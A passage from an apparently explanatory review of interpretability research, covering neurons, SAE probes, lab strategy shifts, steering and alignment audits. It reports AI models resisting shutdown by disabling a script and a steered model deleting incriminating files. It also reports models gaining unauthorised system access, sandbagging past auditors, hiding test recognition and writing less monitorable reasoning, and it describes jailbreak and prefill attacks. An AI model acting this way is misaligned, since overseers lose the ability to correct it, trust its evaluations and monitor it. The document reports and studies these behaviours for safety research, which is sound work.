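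They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This tests the idea of arbitrary packing quite directly, because a neuron always adds the same list of numbers, scaled up or down. A neuron that packed "cat" and "car" together should therefore contribute both whenever it was active.

As the John neuron demonstrates, the figure doesn't show that a neuron is active in only one kind of situation. It also relies on a tool that translates a neuron's contribution into words. Some contributions may have no good translation, such as a signal that only marks the start of a sentence for later layers.

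Two other results answer older objections to working with neurons. When Shone and Dunlap moved a neuron's output to a different layer, it kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, so researchers don't have to reinterpret it for each layer. They also found that the model's knowledge of a fact was usually spread over many neurons, and they had to change many of them to make the model get the fact wrong. But most of those neurons represented related concepts, so a researcher could work out from them how the model recalls a fact, although the explanation would be long.

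Shone and Dunlap then tested the neurons on safety problems, using a Claude agent or a simple search to pick out relevant ones without extra training or labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately trained into a model. Readable neurons thus save researchers some work, even where they don't improve on the best existing tool.

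### More neurons in bigger models

All of Goodfire's figures for how few neurons a model needs came from a single model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in error. In every family of ordinary, dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed for each token still rose:

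| Family | Sizes compared | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

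The number of neurons grows more slowly than the number of parameters, which is somewhat encouraging, but 286,000 neurons is still a lot to read for one token. Anthropic's replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku used about 235 features per token, with a sizeable error. The two figures come from different models and tests, but they suggest that researchers who use learned features instead of neurons have far fewer units to read but lose exactness.

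Most of those neurons will be irrelevant to any particular question, so the number is less alarming. inneratom-ai credits the research group Transluce with showing in November 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be small and faithful.

Goodfire's figure of 7.8% also needs adjusting because it leaves out the model's shared expert, which processes every token and which the researchers left untouched. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. If the researchers had ranked all the neurons together, 12% would have been enough.

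The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends only cooking-related tokens to an expert, that expert's neurons will appear to specialise in cooking. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens by a standard statistical method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. Nobody has run this check on Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on which word a token is.

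### The sceptics

The best-known replies to the essay came within days, before either set of measurements. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, Potts thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Nanda found it interesting but did not think it changed the big picture significantly. Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

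"Hunch" was a fair description of the essay's claims about language models in October, when they rested on preliminary audits. It is less fair after the November studies, which tested neurons by ablating them and by predicting their behavior. Potts's other point has held up better, because the new results make the parts of a network easier to name but don't show how to put 286,000 of them together.

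testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different worry, about the text on which researchers test their explanations. A neuron can look simple on ordinary documents because ordinary documents rarely bring out its odd behaviour. Interpretability is supposed to help most in unfamiliar situations, so testingthewaters wants to see results on gibberish, on strange tokens that make models malfunction, on attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and on puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt. An explanation should also tell a researcher more than they would learn by just reading the prompt.

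This objection applies to nearly every method in the field, but it matters more for a claim as general as "networks are clean". Goodfire could answer it fairly easily by running the same agents on the harder texts.

### Combinations of neurons

Cammarata concedes that it's an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. Some of the evidence that they do comes from Goodfire itself, whose *the world inside neural networks* collects cases in which a model arranges related concepts in a curved shape. The days of the week and the months of the year form loops, and the years of history lie along a smooth curve.

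A single neuron may give little information about a concept that a network represents as a loop. Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle with Monday at the top, and one neuron measures height. Tuesday and Sunday are equally high, so its activation is the same for both, but a second neuron that measures horizontal position would distinguish them. A researcher could describe both neurons correctly and still not notice that together they represent the days as a circle.

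An older result also favours combinations of neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components, the directions along which a network's activations vary most, gave more complete and more interpretable explanations of the image classifier AlexNet than neurons did. AlexNet dates from 2012, so Cammarata could reasonably suspect that its architecture is responsible, as with InceptionV1. But nobody has shown that the same comparison would favour neurons in a modern language model.

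### How 90% and 0.01% can both be right

Cammarata's 90% is the share of poles whose main job a person can name. Hilton's 0.01% is an estimate of how much of a whole model's workings anyone understands. There is no agreed unit for "workings", so Hilton's number only gives a sense of scale. But a rough calculation shows the two figures needn't conflict.

Suppose the residual stream holds 5,000 numbers. A neuron that reads from it through two sets of weights and writes back through a third has 15,000 weights, or 240,000 bits at 16 bits each. A twenty-word description holds perhaps 200 bits, less than a thousandth as much. Much of the detail in the weights may be unimportant, in which case this comparison understates how much a good description captures. But the calculation also ignores attention heads, and a list of separate descriptions leaves out how the neurons work together.

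ARC met the same problem in its tiny 432-parameter network, where it could identify the roles of nearly a third of the 16 neurons. Identifying all 16 roles would not have been enough to deduce the network's accuracy, because ARC would also have needed to know how precisely each neuron performs its role and how the small errors combine.

The neuron results are still good news for the ambitious programme. They suggest that researchers can start from the network's own parts, at least its neurons, and avoid some of the errors introduced by using a substitute for them. Researchers still have to do most of the work of explaining how those parts produce behaviour, and Hilton's objection is about that work.

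## Why did Google DeepMind and Anthropic turn to near-term work?

By October 2026, when Cammarata revived the hope of understanding networks neuron by neuron, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already given up full understanding as its goal, and Anthropic's team was about to announce a similar change. Google DeepMind's researchers changed course partly because they were disappointed with the results of ambitious work, including their own on SAEs. Anthropic's researchers mainly cite new demands from safety work on current models.

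### Testing sparse autoencoders on a practical task

Researchers can't check an SAE's dictionary against a model's true features, because nobody has a list of them. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead compared SAEs with simpler methods on a task that could be defined without mentioning interpretability. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to serve ambitious goals, they should already let researchers do something new.

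The task was to detect whether a user was asking for help with something harmful, even if the user had added a jailbreak, a piece of text meant to bypass a model's safeguards. The 4,046 training examples included harmful requests from one public collection, harmless ones from another, and four kinds of jailbreak. The 3,850 unfamiliar examples came mostly from other collections, with two new jailbreaks. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as requests for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question. The activations came from one layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

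Smith and colleagues compared an ordinary probe, which can use every number in the activations, with an SAE probe, which uses only a few of the SAE's features. They expected the SAE probe to do better on unfamiliar data because it should have to rely on obvious features, such as danger or violence, and would have less freedom to pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless collections.

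The ordinary probe was almost perfect. Its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one, was 1.0 on familiar data and about 0.999 on unfamiliar data. A probe on the best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, an SAE probe did well on new prompts of the familiar kind but worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones. The gap was usually small, but the researchers had predicted that the SAE probe would do better there. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

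Part of the reason was that the SAE lost information that hardly mattered until the prompts changed. The researchers showed this in another experiment by training an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. The probe's score fell by about 0.002 on familiar test data and 0.048 on unfamiliar data. A drop of 0.048 from a nearly perfect score means the probe puts about one in 20 pairs of prompts in the wrong order.

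The comparison was a little unfair to SAEs. The researchers had noticed from one SAE feature that only the harmless collection contained questions, and they corrected this before the final tests. Without this help from the SAE, the ordinary probe might have learned to detect question marks. The ordinary probe's score was also nearly perfect, so the SAE probes could hardly have beaten it.

Smith and colleagues came to doubt whether even a perfect SAE should have performed best. People care about "harmful intent", but the model may not represent it as a single concept, in which case an accurate SAE would have no feature for it. The result is therefore stronger evidence against SAEs as detectors than against SAEs as descriptions of a model. The team said this experiment alone would not have made it change direction.

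### Comparisons with simple methods

Other comparisons gave similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested SAE probes on many different datasets under conditions that should have favoured them, such as few examples, many wrong labels or unfamiliar test data. The probes beat ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of those methods didn't consistently improve the results. It should have if the probes were picking up something the other methods missed.

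*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that SAEs repeatedly showed a promising advantage, which disappeared when the researchers looked harder for a good simple method. For example, SAE features could expose misleading patterns in a dataset, but so could reading the texts that an ordinary probe responded to most strongly. The work was led from MIT but is only partly independent of the Google DeepMind team, because two of its five authors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, belong to that team.

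Smith and colleagues also cite negative results from other groups. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that ordinary probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. Wu and colleagues reported disappointing results from using SAEs for steering, and Farrell and colleagues reported the same for unlearning (making a model forget particular knowledge). The later experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits this pattern, since the best steering direction came from one pair of prompts rather than from an SAE.

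Some results favored SAEs. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that SAEs had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology when they used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues replied, in effect, that this technique does not systematically beat a probe that learns which tokens to attend to. Google DeepMind also mentions a study by Nguyen and colleagues in which SAEs seemed better at detecting personal information, except when all the text was in English.

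Most of these comparisons involve a property that researchers could name in advance and illustrate with labelled examples. In such cases, training a detector directly usually works better. The same seems to be true for neurons, since Shone and Dunlap found that they usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers. SAEs have done better when researchers didn't know what to look for. This is somewhat reassuring for researchers in the ambitious programme, who want a dictionary mainly to discover the unexpected, but the concern about what the dictionary misses remains.

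Google DeepMind's team had other reasons to lose confidence. Larger SAEs kept finding concepts that smaller ones had left in their reconstruction error, so the error evidently contained real features. Most interpretability tools also worked poorly when a large model reasoned at length, used software tools and took many actions. Models had begun to behave in ways that safety researchers had previously only imagined, and they could often study these behaviors with only a partial understanding of the model.

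The team suspects that networks have some orderly structure, which explains the main causes of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. It thinks interpretability has succeeded almost entirely on the orderly part, and is willing to leave the rest unexplained. That choice is sensible for investigating a common fault, but would be a poor one if the most dangerous behaviour comes from the messy part, where Hendrycks and Hiscott expect many risks to arise.

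### How Google DeepMind chooses and tests its work

The strategy that Google DeepMind published on 1 December 2025 is largely a procedure to keep researchers from deceiving themselves. They start with a problem whose solution would help advanced AI go well, and check that it suits their skills, such as manipulating activations or investigating strange behaviour. The team wants results within about ten years. It especially values results that could come within two to five years, because it thinks there is a substantial chance of artificial general intelligence by then.

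They then choose a proxy task. Google DeepMind's criterion is whether success on the task would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the real goal. If it wouldn't, they need another task. Even a good proxy task can mislead, as these examples show:

| Goal | Proxy task | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stop models from acting differently when tested | Suppress this behaviour in one current model | The intervention could cause the misbehaviour that researchers then see |
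| Find hidden goals in powerful systems | Train a goal into a model and have other researchers look for it | In one such game, researchers could find clues by searching the training data |
| Detect deception by future systems | Detect a current model's lies about having faked a test | It may be unclear whether the examples are really deception |

Once they have a task, researchers try the simplest methods first. In the team's example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a simulated computer terminal. When a message warned that the computer would shut down before the model had finished, the model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, occasionally despite instructions to allow the shutdown. This could have been an early sign of self-preservation.

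The team read the model's chain of thought before trying anything more complicated. Gemini seemed confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and let the computer shut down. When the researchers told it that shutting down took absolute priority, it always complied. This change to the prompt confirmed their explanation, so they stopped without examining any activations. The explanation may not apply to other models, though. Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

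For projects that begin with curiosity instead of a task, the team recommends setting a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a prediction that could prove the idea wrong. In one project, researchers compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to check its work. The researchers suspected that the base model could already do this but didn't do so at the right times. They had the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to reconsider. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which is much better evidence for their idea than the original observation.

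The team prefers to study models and behaviour that resemble what future systems might do. It holds projects on tiny models such as GPT-2 small to a higher standard, because their quirks may not carry over to advanced models. This is a large change for a field that developed many of its methods on GPT-2 small, and it contradicts ARC's advice to understand small networks first.

Researchers should develop a new method only when the standard methods fall short on an important task. They should first find out why those methods fail, then compare the new one with them fairly. The new method can be as complicated as necessary, and the team says it would welcome one that came from ambitious reverse engineering, if it worked.

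Lindsey's team at Anthropic was doing similar work with fewer rules. According to Google DeepMind, Lindsey uses objective tasks as a final check but finds them less helpful during the research. One project began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. After a month or two of trying different things, the researchers found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent this character. Until then, they could not define tasks such as strengthening the direction to make the model harder to jailbreak.

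A strict two-week limit might have ended that project. Google DeepMind's team accepts this, but points out that Lindsey's team is likely to find something interesting because it has unusually good judgement and is often the first to examine a new model. Most researchers don't get to examine new models first, and can't be sure their judgement is as good.

### Why Anthropic's priorities changed

Anthropic changed gradually. By May 2026, the interpretability team's web page already described a move from early work on mapping mechanisms to increasing use of those methods on real models. In the 3 December 2026 update, Lindsey wrote that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year. The team now concentrates more on research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside new ways of studying how models think.

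One reason is that a model's chain of thought may be becoming less informative. Suppose planning a break-in takes ten steps of reasoning, and a model can do only two of them without writing anything down. Most of the plan will appear in its chain of thought, where a monitor can find it. If a later model can do all ten steps internally, its chain of thought could show no sign of the plan.

Models seem to be moving in this direction. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude's ability doesn't mean that it uses it to hide anything, but a monitor that relies on written reasoning becomes less effective as models need to write less of it.

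This also complicates Google DeepMind's advice to begin with the simplest methods. Reading the chain of thought explained Gemini's behaviour because Gemini had written about its conflicting instructions. If a model had resolved the conflict without writing about it, the researchers might have learned nothing from its chain of thought. Anthropic's team therefore wants to develop and test monitors that inspect activations directly.

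Another reason is the growing need to explain incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), for example, describes incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation influenced it. Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability.

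Lindsey's team also wants to understand what models learn from alignment training, which often generalises poorly. Attempts to shape Claude's character frequently change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If developers train a model to be honest with customers, they want to know whether it has become more honest in general or only with customers. More behavioural tests can help, but developers can only test the situations they think of. Examining the model's internals might show how broad the change is, but researchers cannot yet do this reliably.

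These reasons to work on present problems would apply even if the attempt to decompose whole models were going well. Google DeepMind's case depends more on disappointment with ambitious work. Someone who thinks the neuron results have revived that work could therefore reject part of Google DeepMind's argument and still accept most of Anthropic's.

Both teams work for companies that sell AI models, so they may also have had a commercial motive. Google DeepMind's team denies that it changed direction to prove its usefulness to Google. It says it has a lot of autonomy and that researchers outside AI companies had argued for similar priorities. The outside support shows that people without the same incentive found the argument convincing, though it doesn't rule out an employer's influence.

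### Can researchers plan for breakthroughs?

A commenter on Google DeepMind's strategy doubts that major discoveries come from this kind of planning. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. If they had considered only projects likely to prove useful within ten years, they might have worked on something else.

Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) makes a similar argument using the history of glassmaking. In 1600, craftsmen in Murano, near Venice, were turning fine glass into spectacles. A few years later, Galileo made a telescope and won support from the Venetian Senate by showing that it could reveal distant ships. Pointing it at the sky had no practical purpose, but doing so produced direct evidence that the Earth was one planet among others. Bau thinks AI offers a comparable opportunity to study what thinking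 is, because it gives researchers a second example of thinking that they can take apart.

A reader objected that Galileo was trying to answer some of the biggest questions of his time, not just following idle curiosity. Bau agreed and revised the essay. The corrected story still supports basic research, but of a fairly purposeful kind. Practical work also deserves some of the credit, since spectacle makers invented the telescope.

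Bau also has different goals from Google DeepMind. Bau sees catching deceptive AI as only one purpose of interpretability, and thinks helping people learn from AI matters more. A researcher with that aim has less reason to choose problems by their effect on AI safety. Google DeepMind accepts this, but would still want such a researcher to test each insight on an objective task.

Google DeepMind's team concedes that the objection about breakthroughs might be right, and says its members disagree about how much undirected research to do. The team would like some of the field to continue undirected research. But it thinks researchers are already drawn to this work because they enjoy it, so the next person to choose a project should probably pick something more practical. The team admits that it is hard to tell how crowded ambitious research is. Its argument also weakens as more researchers take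 its advice, and by December 2026 Anthropic's team had moved in the same direction.

Another participant in the discussion replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, and that several imperfect safety measures could together prevent a catastrophe. The original commenter thought that preventing one this way would take luck. They wanted more work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and let people know in advance that a solution would work. Mechanistic interpretability's turn towards engineering worried them because it was one of only two areas of AI safety that seemed reliably beneficial to them.

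Part of this disagreement is about how researchers can tell whether they are making progress. Google DeepMind's team compares basic science without clear milestones to fumbling in the dark. Gao thinks increasingly strict tests of faithfulness can provide those milestones without a safety task.

### Do proxy tasks reward understanding?

*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review sympathetic to the new strategy, warns that the strategy's proxy tasks are vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people try to maximise it. The harder researchers work to improve a score, the more likely they are to exploit some peculiarity of the task unrelated to the original goal.

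Google DeepMind's team gives the same warning and tells researchers to keep looking for ways a task could diverge from its goal. This should catch some problems, but it relies on researchers to notice weaknesses in a task they are doing well on.

A more hostile critic argues that researchers doing near-term interpretability judge their work by two standards, whether it helps them understand a model and whether it improves a safety measure. Improvement is easier to see than understanding, so the second standard gradually replaces the first. Researchers then do the extra work of studying a model's internals, but can't justify continuing a project just because it is teaching them something.

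The critic's main example is a method developed at Anthropic and described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). It uses two copies of the language model under study. One learns to describe an activation in ordinary language, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from that description. If the second copy succeeds, the description must have preserved a lot of information about the activation.

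But a useful description can still be partly false. The first copy is a language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain. For instance, if the prompt sounds like a test, it might report that the model suspects one. Researchers also can't trace which part of the activation led to which part of the description. The critic concludes that the method provides no mechanistic understanding and might be unsafe to rely on as a monitor.

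The first conclusion seems right, but the second is premature. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used independent methods to check the findings they present from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In a separate test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and those with access to the descriptions did better than those using other tools. The agents could succeed even without seeing the model's training data, so they weren't relying on the shortcut that weakened the earlier game. Imperfect descriptions are a much smaller problem for an investigator, who can treat them as leads and check them, than for someone who wants to act on every description automatically.

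Google DeepMind answers the general objection by arguing that a proxy task can test understanding. For example, researchers can delete a refusal direction to see whether a chatbot complies, or use an explanation to find the smallest change to a prompt that stops a model from deceiving someone. A correct explanation helps with these tasks, but a shallow one can be enough. Deleting a refusal direction can make a chatbot comply even if nobody knows how the model decides that a request is harmful.

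### Will the results apply to future systems?

Near-term tools could also fail if future AI systems turn out to be very different from today's. Google DeepMind's team says this would undermine nearly all experimental safety research. It expects the first truly dangerous systems to be fairly similar to today's language models if they arrive soon. If they arrive later, it thinks researchers who have kept studying the newest systems will be well placed to adapt. The team also points out that much of what researchers learn by pursuing full understanding doesn't transfer well to new systems either.

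A commenter who supports the new strategy worried that methods that work on current models may fail on future ones, which will probably be better at recognising tests and may in some cases try to defeat them. In a prefill attack, researchers force a model to begin its answer with words such as "My secret plan is", then let it continue. This works well on current models, perhaps because they don't recognise the trick. The commenter would therefore train a model to recognise it and see which methods still work. Otherwise, researchers might choose prefill attacks over white-box methods because of a weakness that future models probably won't have.

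A reply in the same discussion accepted this for narrow questions but preferred real behaviour where it was available, because artificial models have their own peculiarities. The decline in monitorability supports the commenter's view. Reading the chain of thought worked very well on the shutdown problem in 2025, but within about a year both Anthropic and OpenAI had reported models on which such methods might work less well.

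Some problems have no good proxy task. For example, future models might reason in lists of numbers instead of words, which would make deception much harder to detect. Google DeepMind's team considers this problem extremely important but doesn't know enough about how such models would work to study it productively, so it would usually wait. Waiting is the clearest drawback of its approach, because a problem could become urgent before researchers have a realistic way to practise on it.

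### The basic science that both teams keep

Both teams still do basic research. Google DeepMind still wants to know whether models have goals and beliefs, what they learn during training, and how they weigh many considerations in a difficult decision. It also kept SAEs as a tool for exploration. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues recommended that SAE researchers investigate the method's fundamental limitations and put less effort into small reductions in its error.

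Anthropic's team continues to study model cognition and how training generalises, and it still develops methods that are not tied to an immediate safety task. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improvement to the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. The original tool estimates how small changes in an activation would affect the model's later computation, then averages these estimates over many positions in a collection of text, but very noisy estimates at some positions spoil the average. The new version groups similar activations, makes a separate estimate for each group, and learns to ignore most of the bad estimates. In their tests, it more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

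## What have the near-term tools achieved?

Google DeepMind's team thinks near-term work should make progress on a real problem and beat simpler methods in a fair comparison. The tools have met this standard to varying degrees. Probes that detect misuse now run in commercial systems using little compute, and researchers used steering to learn something about Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they could not have learned from its answers alone. Tools that try to read a model's thoughts have given investigators useful leads, but Anthropic learned most of what it did from its 2026 security incidents through black-box experiments.

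### Steering a model that recognises tests

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report on that model, describes 100 invented scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave, for example by destroying evidence against itself. Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in all of them. But in more than 80% it said it seemed to be in a test, so its answers couldn't show how it would act if it thought the situation was real.

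Anthropic's researchers exaggerated the differences between Sonnet 4.5 and an older model, Sonnet 4, using a method that is close to black-box because it needs only the scores that each model gives to possible next tokens. They subtracted Sonnet 4's scores from Sonnet 4.5's and added the difference to Sonnet 4.5's scores. If Sonnet 4 gives a token a score of 1 and Sonnet 4.5 gives it 2, the exaggerated model gives it 3. The exaggerated model said more often that it was being tested, including in a scenario where Sonnet 4.5 had not said so. This suggests that Sonnet 4.5 can recognise a test without saying so, but it doesn't show that the recognition changes what the model does.

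To find out, the researchers weakened the recognition by steering the model away from fourteen directions, one at a time, at every token. Four of the directions came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers subtracted the model's activations on the second sentence from those on the first to get a direction for "fictional rather than real". The best-known version of the experiment used a direction from a single pair. The other ten directions were SAE features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream".

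| Test | Answers that mentioned a test, before steering | Misbehaviour before steering | Misbehaviour after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | At most a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the tempting scenarios, all fourteen directions made the model mention tests less often, but only some led to misbehaviour. As a control, the researchers steered against ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen ones. These had a smaller effect on how often the model mentioned tests and never caused misbehaviour, so the strength of the steering alone doesn't explain the result.

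The control is a less exact comparison for the directions from prompt pairs, though, because the researchers gave only the chosen and random SAE features the same length. They also adjusted the steering strength by hand to get the largest effect that left the model coherent.

In one scenario, the model played a company's AI assistant whose misconduct was about to come to light. Without steering, it refused to delete the incriminating files and didn't mention a test. After steering, it deleted them. One explanation is that the unsteered model had recognised the test without saying so. But the steered model also didn't discuss the deletion, which is unusual when models misbehave in these scenarios, so the steering may instead have made it reason less carefully.

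Longer tests, in which another AI system played the other roles, gave clearer results for two directions. Steering against "Fake or suspicious content" or the fictional–real direction increased several kinds of worrying behaviour, and the strongest effects were much larger than those from steering random features. The model followed harmful instructions more readily, but it didn't start pursuing hidden goals.

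The main result is fairly reassuring. Even under the most disruptive steering, Sonnet 4.5 behaved better than Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the tempting scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage tests. A version of Sonnet 4.5 from partway through training was more sensitive to steering and sometimes behaved worse than Sonnet 4. Some, but not all, of the apparent improvement during training therefore probably came from the model recognising tests.

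Steering a model along a direction may affect its behaviour more than the direction does by itself. In 1,000 ordinary responses from the earlier version of the model, the researchers' evaluation-awareness features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance, and most of the variation had other causes.

Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* names this work as an influence on Google DeepMind's change of strategy. The work deserves that role, because the exaggerated model could only suggest that a model recognised a test without saying so, while steering could test the effects of that recognition. It did not solve the problem, and Anthropic concluded that it still needed more realistic tests. Anthropic also reported that the later Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested. Sonnet 5's activations also largely distinguished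 tests from real use, although the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

### Looking for planted flaws

With an ordinary model, nobody knows how many problems an audit has missed. In an auditing game, researchers plant a flaw in the model, so they can check whether the audit finds it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models, the automatic scoring systems used in training, would rate highly. Its training data included invented reports of odd biases in these systems, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate, and it acted even on biases that its training had never rewarded. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all identified the objective, while the fourth,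 which could only converse with the model, did not.

The successful teams had access to the model's internals, but they could also search the training data. SAEs helped them, and so did purely behavioural methods, such as having the model write the user's side of a conversation, where it had not learned to hide the objective. The game therefore shows that good access helps auditors, but not how much of the benefit came from interpretability.

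AI agents now do much of the searching, so researchers can repeat an audit many times and measure a success rate. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported that an agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Combining findings from many parallel investigations raised this to 42%, a useful gain, though it came from running more searches.

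*AuditBench* (2026) compared tools more directly, on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. White-box tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools that used other models to write varied prompts. Some tools that did well by themselves were of little use to the agent. For instance, a tool might return one true clue and nine misleading ones, and an agent could run out of time following up the misleading ones.

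White-box tools did better in the audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, which used a single misaligned model instead of many. The value of internal access probably depends on the flaw and on what else the auditor can use. Asking about many countries may be enough to find a hidden loyalty that appears whenever someone mentions a certain one, but an auditor could try prompts for a long time without finding a loyalty that appears only after an obscure phrase.

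Auditors did much worse in a game about sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and their collaborators had one team prepare several models, some of which sandbagged. Another team tried black-box methods, white-box methods and further training, but could not reliably tell which models were sandbagging. Some models imitated a weaker model well enough to defeat the black-box methods. The white-box methods, which use a model's internals, looked more promising but were also unreliable.

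Further training was the most useful approach. It restored the hidden abilities even with a single correct example of the task. But it also improved some honest models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer who only wants to know how capable a model is could still use it without understanding how the model hid its abilities.

### Tools that put activations into words

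An investigator still has to interpret the features that an SAE finds. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the company's earlier tools taught it a great deal but "don't speak for themselves". Several newer methods produce words directly.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Researchers insert an activation into the oracle as though it were part of the prompt, then ask something like "What is this model trying to do?" During training, the oracle sees many activations with questions whose answers are known. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen et al., 2025) found that such models could reveal facts and harmful tendencies that other researchers had trained into a model, even when the input text contained no sign of them. On four practical tasks, the best oracles equalled or beat earlier white-box methods.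 They were the best method of any kind on three of the tasks, and a black-box method did better on the fourth.

Oracles can give unfounded answers because they aren't limited to reporting what an activation contains. If an investigator asks for a model's secret, the oracle may give a plausible one even when the model has none. One simple precaution is to ask the same question about an ordinary model and check whether the oracle reports a secret there too.

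Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe activations without being asked a question. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, researchers train two copies of the model together using reinforcement learning. One copy, called the verbalizer, describes activations, and the other reconstructs them from the descriptions. The researchers reward the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, which gives NLAs a check that oracles lack.

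But the reward applies to the whole description, not to each statement. Suppose the verbalizer writes, "The user is angry, wants a refund and may be running a test." If the first two statements are enough for a good reconstruction, the third could be false without lowering the reward much. The two copies could also come to use a phrase in an unusual way that still allows a good reconstruction but misleads a human reader.

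The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, uses calculus instead of a second language model. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities: each entry says how much one number in a later layer changes when one number in an earlier layer rises slightly. Write h for an activation in a middle layer and J for the average of these tables over many positions in a collection of text. The lens then computes

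word scores = U × normalise(J × h)

where "normalise" is the adjustment that the model makes after its last layer, and U is the matrix it uses to turn the result into a score for each token. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* defines the lens by these same steps. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and treats the middle-layer activation as though it had already reached the end of the model.

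The highest-scoring words often name concepts that the model is working with but has not written down. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* describes Anthropic's claim that a small set of these patterns serves as a kind of working memory. Anthropic compares it to the "global workspace" in theories of consciousness. Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains an experiment in which interfering with the representation of "Spanish" left the model's automatic handling of the language intact, but the model could no longer properly report or reason about the fact that the text was in Spanish. This is good evidence that the lens identifies something the model uses, at least in that case.

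Other researchers have tried the lens on models with public weights. Anthropic invited commentaries from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, including one in which Nanda reports an independent replication of some of the findings. Researchers can use the lens as a tool without accepting the comparison with consciousness.

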